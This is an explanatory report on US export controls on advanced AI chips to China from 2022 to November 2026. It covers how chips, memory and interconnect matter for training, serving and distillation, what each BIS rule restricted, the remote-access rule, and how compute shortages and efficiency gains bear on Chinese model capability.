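# Export controls on advanced AI chips: do they still limit frontier training and large-scale distillation?

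## What AI chips do, and what the dispute is about

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and it has changed them several times, most recently in November 2026. The reasoning behind the rules is that training and running AI models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic and a handful of companies outside China make the best chips for it, so a government that can withhold the chips should be able to hold back the models. China has plenty of data, engineers and factories. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* points out that compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, is one of the few ingredients that is both scarce and possible to control.

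Chinese companies have nonetheless released models close to the best American ones, and people who follow the subject draw opposite conclusions from this. Much of their disagreement is about what the chips are used for.

### What an AI chip does

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, a computer performs multiplications and additions using the parameters. During training, the computer repeats this over a huge body of text, working backwards after each guess to adjust the parameters so that the next guess is slightly better. Many of these calculations do not depend on one another, so a processor that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary one.

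The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which keep the name of the graphics chips they descend from. Engineers count a chip's work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and measure its speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so developers have moved much of their work to 8 bits or fewer.

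Real training runs fall well short of the peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips in the main stage of training reach 15 to 35 percent of it. If a run needs 10^25 operations and an H100 manages a third of its peak, one chip would need about 960 years. Ten thousand chips would need five weeks if they could share the work perfectly. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, they would cost $340 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that frontier projects (those at or near the highest general capability of their day) need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

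### Memory and interconnect

An AI chip's speed depends on how quickly it can read data from memory, as well as how quickly it does arithmetic. A model's parameters sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory that manufacturers stack and package beside the processor. The essay *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model that fills 1.6 terabytes and is spread over 20 H100s. The chips take about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token but about 27 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory, so the arithmetic units are busy roughly 0.2 percent of the time. The example somewhat overstates the H100's speed, but this hardly matters when the gap is several hundredfold. The usual remedy is to answer many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them.

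Two chips that calculate equally fast can differ in value because of their memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates no faster than the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

Chips that train a model together each handle a share of the text or a slice of the model, and they must repeatedly combine their results before the run can continue. The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect. At large scale, the traffic often takes more time than the arithmetic, according to *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* (Jung, 2025). Jung works for Panmnesia, a vendor in this field, and has a commercial reason to stress the point, but chip designers plainly treat interconnect as worth paying for. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, kept the same peak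 arithmetic but had slower links.

Analysts usually add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of one H100. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. The US rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is 989 times 16, or about 15,800.

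Neither measure accounts for memory or interconnect. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) offers an index that does. By Li's index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports. A count in H100e is a fair guide to how much arithmetic a country can do, but a weaker guide to how many users it can serve.

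### Four uses of compute

AI labs, the companies that develop models, use their chips in four ways. The first is research experiments, which include training small trial models, comparing training recipes, generating synthetic training data, and sometimes training whole models that are never released. The second is pretraining, the long first stage of making a model, in which it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The third is post-training, which teaches the model reasoning, tool use and conduct. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, a checker scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The fourth is serving, or inference, which means running the finished model for users.

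These uses place different demands on the hardware. Pretraining needs thousands of tightly linked chips for weeks. RL spends much of its time generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as serving, so memory matters more than in pretraining and the arithmetic units are idle more often. Serving is easy to split across many separate sites.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs, which produce the finished models, took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and less than a quarter at two Chinese developers. Developers also need compute to serve their models to users. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI counts $4.1 billion of compute for research and training and infers another $2.7 billion for serving.

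A lab can therefore be short of chips and still release a strong flagship model. Managers can keep enough chips for the final training run by cutting experiments or turning customers away. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 to great acclaim and then had to look for more GPUs because demand had overwhelmed its capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026).

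### Active parameters, open weights and distillation

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, for example, might route each token through only 50 billion of them, which are called the active parameters. With one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, a token takes about 100 billion operations instead of 2 trillion, but all trillion parameters must still be held in memory. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much compute training takes, though it does determine how much hardware a user needs. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. A standard Nvidia server with eight B200 chips holds 1.44 terabytes, which leaves almost no working memory. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, concluded that the model does not fit on one of these servers.

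Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. The developer may still keep the training data and methods private, so open-weight is less than open source, as the Stanford computer scientist James Landay explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. When outsiders can run a model on their own machines, its developer doesn't have to supply chips for every user. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor, thinks Chinese labs give their models away partly because they are short of the computing capacity to serve users.

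Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose a developer asks the teacher how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. The teacher answers that 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours and 16:40 to 17:05 is another 25 minutes, so the journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes. The developer saves the question and answer as a pair. In training, the student sees the question and the opening words "14:40 to", and the software adjusts the student's parameters to make "16:40" a more likely continuation. It then does the same for each remaining token in the answer. One such pair teaches the student almost nothing, but several hundred thousand of them, on varied problems, can pass on a way of working through problems as well as the answers.

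The teacher can also invent tasks for the student's RL or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to collect outputs for both purposes. Labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions without objection. The dispute is over unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains on the outputs of another company's model in violation of that company's terms of use or regional restrictions. An extraction campaign is an organized, high-volume effort to collect outputs for unauthorized distillation.

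### The companies

Six Chinese developers appear repeatedly in the evidence. DeepSeek shocked financial markets in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that matched leading American systems at much lower cost. Moonshot AI has roughly 300 employees and makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM. MiniMax makes language models and the Hailuo video generator. Z.ai and MiniMax are unusually well documented because both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spend on compute. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has put much of its effort into models that recommend videos, as the historian Chris Miller notes in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

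Nvidia's chips made up about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Like most chip designers, Nvidia doesn't manufacture its own chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend series, and relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US controls restrict its access to TSMC.

### Two readings of the same models

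China's Kimi K3 intensified the dispute. Fortune (2026) called it a remarkable closing of the gap, achieved despite the controls and at least six months sooner than many observers had expected. On this reading, Chinese engineers learned to work more efficiently because chips were scarce. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs...*, argued that a small lab can "compress the compute needed to make a frontier model", even if it cannot afford to serve one. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, arguing that leaks are a secondary problem because the policy rests on an outdated, hardware-centered idea of AI.

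Defenders of the controls argue that the same models were built partly with smuggled chips and chips rented in data centers abroad, and that they gained some of their abilities from American models through distillation. Anthropic made this case in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running extraction campaigns. It argued that outsiders cannot see the extraction and so mistake its results for proof that the controls have failed.

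Distillation probably cannot carry the whole explanation. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results impossible to account for by distillation alone, and the head of the model-ranking company Arena told The Information much the same. These were first impressions, though, and they leave plenty of room for distillation to have helped. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave something to each side: talent and good research had made up for much of Moonshot's shortage, and Chinese companies could in any case easily rent GPUs abroad. (Patel was writing before the BIS rule of November 2026, which aims at exactly that.)

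The most vocal parties to the dispute have money at stake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and has long supported the controls. Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, which sells the chips, until it announced his resignation in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the view of Huang's camp, which is that tighter rules would only speed China's move towards self-reliance.

The gap between the best Chinese and American models, which both sides cite as evidence, does not show whether the controls work. It could be small because the controls did nothing, or because they did real damage that Chinese labs partly made up for by other means. Measuring the controls' effect would require a comparison with the models China would have built with unrestricted chips, which nobody can observe. American Action Forum, drawing on Cold War technology controls, argues that such measures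 can slow a rival but not stop it. A policy meant to slow China could be working even while Chinese models keep improving.

### Three questions

The dispute can be split into three questions that evidence can help answer: whether the controls reduce China's supply of chips, whether a chip shortage makes Chinese models less capable, and whether a shortage limits how much Chinese developers can distill.

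Any count of China's AI chips depends on whether it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Chinese lab can rent chips by the hour in a Malaysian data center, and they train models as well as the same chips would in China. A low count would not prove that the controls caused it, because Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones anyway. The effect of the controls may also reverse over time. Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said that tighter rules squeeze supply in the short term and give Beijing more reason to speed up development of its own chips.

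The number of chips a lab has and how well it uses them affect both the ability of its best model and the number of people who can use it. In July 2025, Miller judged that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality but may have made deployment at scale harder. That judgment predates the models of 2026, but the distinction between quality and deployment still holds.

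Distillation uses computing in two places. The teacher model generates its answers on the American company's chips, which export controls don't take away. The student model trains on whatever chips its developer can get. Anthropic argues that chip limits restrict both direct training and "the scale of illicit distillation", because using extracted material in bulk takes advanced hardware. That is plausible for RL, where the student must generate many attempts of its own. It is less obvious for training on saved answers, because the teacher has already done the compute-heavy reasoning. If such training takes little enough compute, controls that seriously hamper a lab's own pretraining could leave its distillation almost unaffected, and would give it another reason to distill.

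## What the US rules restrict, from October 2022 to November 2026

The chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations, through which BIS controls goods that have both civilian and military uses. Most of the rules require a license rather than ban exports outright. BIS publishes a technical description of a product and a list of destinations, and anyone who wants to send a matching product to a listed destination has to apply for a license. For the best AI chips bound for China, BIS has usually applied a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses the license unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant it.

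TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. The chips remain under US control after they are sold, so an owner may need a license to ship one from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or to put it to a new use within the same country (an in-country transfer). China is in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

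When a technical limit is precise, chip designers also know exactly how much performance they may sell. Nvidia built three chips for China (the A800, H800 and H20) to fit under successive limits, and BIS responded each time by changing what it measured.

### October 2022: arithmetic and links together

BIS issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It argued that advanced AI chips help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and repeated the argument in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second.

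Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, peaks at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 times 16, or 4,992. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, but 624 times 8 is also 4,992, so a designer can't lower the TPP by quoting the speed at a different precision. The A100's links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS evidently set both thresholds to catch this chip. The H100 far exceeded them, with a TPP of 15,824 and links of 900 gigabytes per second.

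The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with the same cut. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy these chips, which calculated as fast as the best in the world. Slower links hurt large training runs, but programmers can recover some of the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

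### October 2023: total processing performance and density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on interconnect bandwidth. A TPP of 4,800 or more was now enough to bring a data center chip under the strictest controls, so the A800 and H800 needed licenses, like the A100 and H100 they were based on.

A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to evade. A designer could split an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and sell them as a set. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters (counting only silicon made with modern transistors). The H100, at 814 square millimeters, has a density of about 19.4, and each quarter of it would have the same density. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 faced the strictest controls if its density reached 5.92. The A100, at about 6.0, was again just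 over the threshold.

A second band covered weaker chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell some of these to China after notifying BIS.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, peaks at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower band, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

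| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | License needed | License needed |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free to sell | License needed |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | License needed | License needed |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Free to sell | License needed |
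| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for pretraining. But the 2023 rule didn't limit memory, and it dropped the earlier limit on links between chips. Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, and kept the H100's full 900-gigabyte-per-second links. The H20 can match or beat the H100 at serving models and generating RL attempts, which depend more on memory. BIS chose a measure suited to pretraining shortly before developers began putting much more of their compute into other work.

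### Chipmaking tools and memory

The October 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking tools, because limits on finished chips would matter less if China could make equally good ones. It required licenses for equipment going to Chinese factories that produce advanced logic or memory chips, and it barred Americans from helping those factories without permission. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the tool controls on the same day that the new chip thresholds were issued. The tool rules depend heavily on allies, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment.

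BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). A Chinese company such as Huawei can design a fast processor and have it made in China, but it still needs HBM to supply the processor with data quickly enough. The threshold was low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production. In the same package, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that need a license for goods most others can buy freely. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the memory control as a way to prevent workarounds and notes that the rule still let less advanced Chinese factories receive limited exports.

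The memory control applied only to stacks sold on their own. When a manufacturer had already packaged the memory with a processor, BIS assessed the processor instead, so the H20, with its 96 gigabytes of HBM, stayed legal for another four months.

### The H20 letter and the AI Diffusion Rule

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. BIS can place a requirement on a single company this way without publishing a rule. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The controls now took account of how fast a processor reads its memory. The administration reversed itself that summer and agreed to license H20 sales in return for a share of the revenue.

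The AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger scheme, was failing at about the same time. BIS had issued it in the last days of the Biden administration as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and it required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. Eighteen close allies could buy with few limits, most other countries got quotas, and D:5 countries faced denial. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule was meant to stop Huawei and other Chinese companies from getting restricted chips through third-party buyers, or renting data centers abroad that had bought the chips legitimately. A worldwide license requirement would have let BIS see those purchases before they happened.

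The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months.

### January 2026: the H200 becomes eligible

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on January 15, 2026. The license requirement stayed, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

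The rule names two chips that fit its limits. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X performs 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is far over the limit. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia designed a chip to fit the rule. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin.

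Applicants must meet many conditions. They must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China or seven other places. An American laboratory with no financial tie to the parties must test, in the United States, a sample of each shipment. BIS expected about a hundred additional applications a year.

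The looser policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. As a result, a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a license for an H200 in Shanghai than for the same chip in Malaysia.

### The opening for subsidiaries abroad

The second chip rule, which took effect on November 17, 2023, introduced the restriction on subsidiaries. It required a license to send advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company operated. Without this restriction, a Chinese developer could have set up a Malaysian subsidiary and ordered H100s for delivery there.

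The AI Diffusion Rule accidentally created doubt about whether the 2023 license requirement still covered the most powerful chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement was originally in section 744.23 of the regulations, among the controls on particular users. The Diffusion Rule moved the part about the most powerful chips to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the part that had moved still applied. The requirement for the weaker band of chips had stayed in section 744.23, so it was not in doubt.

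In principle, a subsidiary of Alibaba in Southeast Asia could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, while its parent needed a license for the H200. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that officials feared this. An unsigned paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" then circulated in Washington, according to a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued its guidance, which stated that the license requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States, because it predated the Diffusion Rule and the promise of non-enforcement covered only what that rule had added. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips.

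Critics took the guidance as an admission that BIS had failed to enforce its controls. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington research institute that favors tighter controls, argued that BIS had left the opening in place for a year. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that Chinese companies had very likely bought Blackwell chips at scale. BIS replied that it had only clarified a requirement in force since 2023. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because a Commerce Department letter already barred such sales without a license. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that trade lawyers also saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. China's commerce ministry nonetheless accused Washington of abusing export controls.

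BIS has the stronger legal argument. Its January 2026 rule, published four months before anyone publicly raised the alarm, explicitly kept the presumption of denial for these subsidiaries, which would make little sense if they no longer needed licenses. On this reading, any exporter who sold to them without a license broke the law, so Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises companies to consider whether to report past sales. BIS nonetheless allowed legitimate data centers, until further notice, to keep using and servicing the chips they already had. FDD objected to this, and also complained that BIS had added no new duty for chip makers to check where their orders end up.

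### November 2026: rented chips

The guidance covered buying chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them from a data center that someone else owned. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets such rentals. It took effect on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, meaning one that applies before the public has commented.

The new section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers of advanced chips. The sender needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that gives significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its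 policy on selling chips to the same company's subsidiary.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At a third of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about 15 months for a training run of 10^25 operations. Frontier projects are far larger, so the limit rules out unlicensed frontier training at any one site, but a job that needs only a few hundred chips remains legal.

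Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Otherwise, several companies or buildings could split the load and each stay under the threshold. The firm lists the threshold and this method of adding up sites among the key issues on which companies should consider commenting. The method matters a good deal for the policy because serving and the generation of RL attempts can run at sites that barely communicate. A developer that rented 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centers might stay within the rule, depending on how strictly BIS reads "linked".

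The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese lab above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a license, even if it took no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply. But the requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States.

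BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the models that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them a comparable threat. The exemption matters to ByteDance, whose main business depends on such models. It will also be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model, and the data center has to find out which one its customer is doing.

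Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor has to apply for one.

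Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

The last part of the rule concerns foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry cannot easily tell who is behind an order, and a designer may describe a data center chip as something weaker. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless BIS trusts the designer or a reliable party vouches that the chip is too small to qualify. McGuire had complained in May that the guidance left a gap in these checks. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the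 designer or its parent is based in a country to which exporting the chips requires a license. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, authorizes it to regulate exports, reexports and transfers of "items". A chip is an item, but renting time on a chip in Malaysia is arguably a service. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that physical export controls do not cover remote access and introduced a bill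 to extend them to it.

To avoid this problem, BIS licenses the movement of the chip and asks what the chip will be used for, rather than claiming to license the rental itself. It has long done the same with goods that might end up in weapons programs, and it calls this approach "a logical extension of existing controls". The regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, so BIS can argue that its controls cover a data center that takes on Chinese customers later.

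That reasoning looks solid for chips sold after November 19. It is weaker for chips that were already installed and serving Chinese customers, because nobody is exporting them or changing their use. Under the rule, operators of these chips could face "future export restrictions" if they have no license after 90 days. This puts pressure on companies that will want more chips, whether or not their existing service is illegal. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier deployments "contestable".

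### Enforcement, and what Congress may add

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS now has to enforce and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen this happen before. The reason seems to be a quarrel inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

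If Trump is right about Lutnick, how strict the controls are depends on relations with China as well as on the written thresholds. BIS also needs help from countries that profit from their data centers. Under the November rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new license requirements. Malaysia has said it will not let itself be used to get around export controls.

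The House has passed Lawler's bill, which would settle most of the doubt about remote access if it became law. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses to export advanced chips to China, having the Commerce Department track chips after export, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

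## Why fewer chips should mean weaker models, and how efficiency changes that

The export rules restrict hardware, but Washington's main concern is what Chinese models can do. The amount of training computation available to a developer can be calculated almost directly from the chips it has and how long they run. The same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year as developers find better methods, and the theoretical case for the controls depends largely on who benefits from those methods.

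### From chips to a trained model

Engineers estimate the compute for a pretraining run with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. The forward pass, which predicts the next token, takes 2 operations per active parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or about 4. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP.

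A second formula gives the time:

training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips actually reach. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times larger than the one above. Each chip peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The run would take about 146 days, compared with two years on 20,000 H100s.

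The 40 percent is somewhat optimistic, since Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent. At 25 percent, the 100,000 chips would need 234 days. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the time. With either adjustment, the lab with a fifth of the chips would still need five times as long as the other.

No lab would let a run go on for two years, because the design would be out of date before the model was finished. The lab with 20,000 chips would more likely run them for the same 146 days and use only 10^26 FLOP. It would have to train a smaller model, use less text, or both. If it cut both equally, each would shrink by a factor of about 2.2.

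The resulting model would be worse, but not five times worse. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites such laws for language, protein structure prediction and recommendation models. Each tenfold increase in compute typically removes a similar fraction of the error that more training could still remove. Supporters of the controls can point out that fewer chips predictably mean a weaker model. But compute has diminishing returns, so a lab can lose most of its chips and still train a model that users would find hard to tell from the leader's on many tasks.

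### Chips for experiments, users and AI researchers

In the example, every chip goes to a single training run, which no lab does. If the developer with 100,000 H100s keeps three quarters of them for other work, its run takes 585 days instead of 146.

Experiments need a lot of chips because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Researchers test an idea on a small model, then on larger and larger ones, before using it in a full-scale training run. A lab that is short of chips tests fewer ideas or risks using ones it has tested only at small scale. Much of the harm would appear in its next generation of models, which is one reason to be careful about judging the controls by a single strong release.

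Serving a model takes less compute per token than training it, because producing a token requires only a forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter instead of 6. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was pretrained on, serving has used as much compute as pretraining did. For the model trained on 33 trillion tokens, that is about 100 trillion tokens. Generating attempts for RL also takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and training on those attempts takes additional compute.

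AI systems that do AI research add another demand for computing power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main findings were that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks.

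Anthropic sped up without an unusual increase in training compute, but this weakens the case for chip controls less than it first appears, because the AI models doing the research also run on chips. A company used to need people to come up with ideas and chips to test them. Now it can also use chips to run more copies of its best model, which write the code and plan the tests, before anyone outside the company has access to that model. Engineers, whom China has in abundance, therefore become a smaller part of what a lab needs.

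How far this goes depends on whether the AI researchers run out of chips for experiments. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the most pessimistic views, under which a lack of compute for experiments would already have stopped the gains. He still finds it plausible that the shortage will have an effect later. If it does, it will affect the labs with the most chips last.

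### The efficiency objection

Training methods improve quickly, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of how fast better algorithms make language models more efficient. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models to estimate an improvement of about threefold a year.

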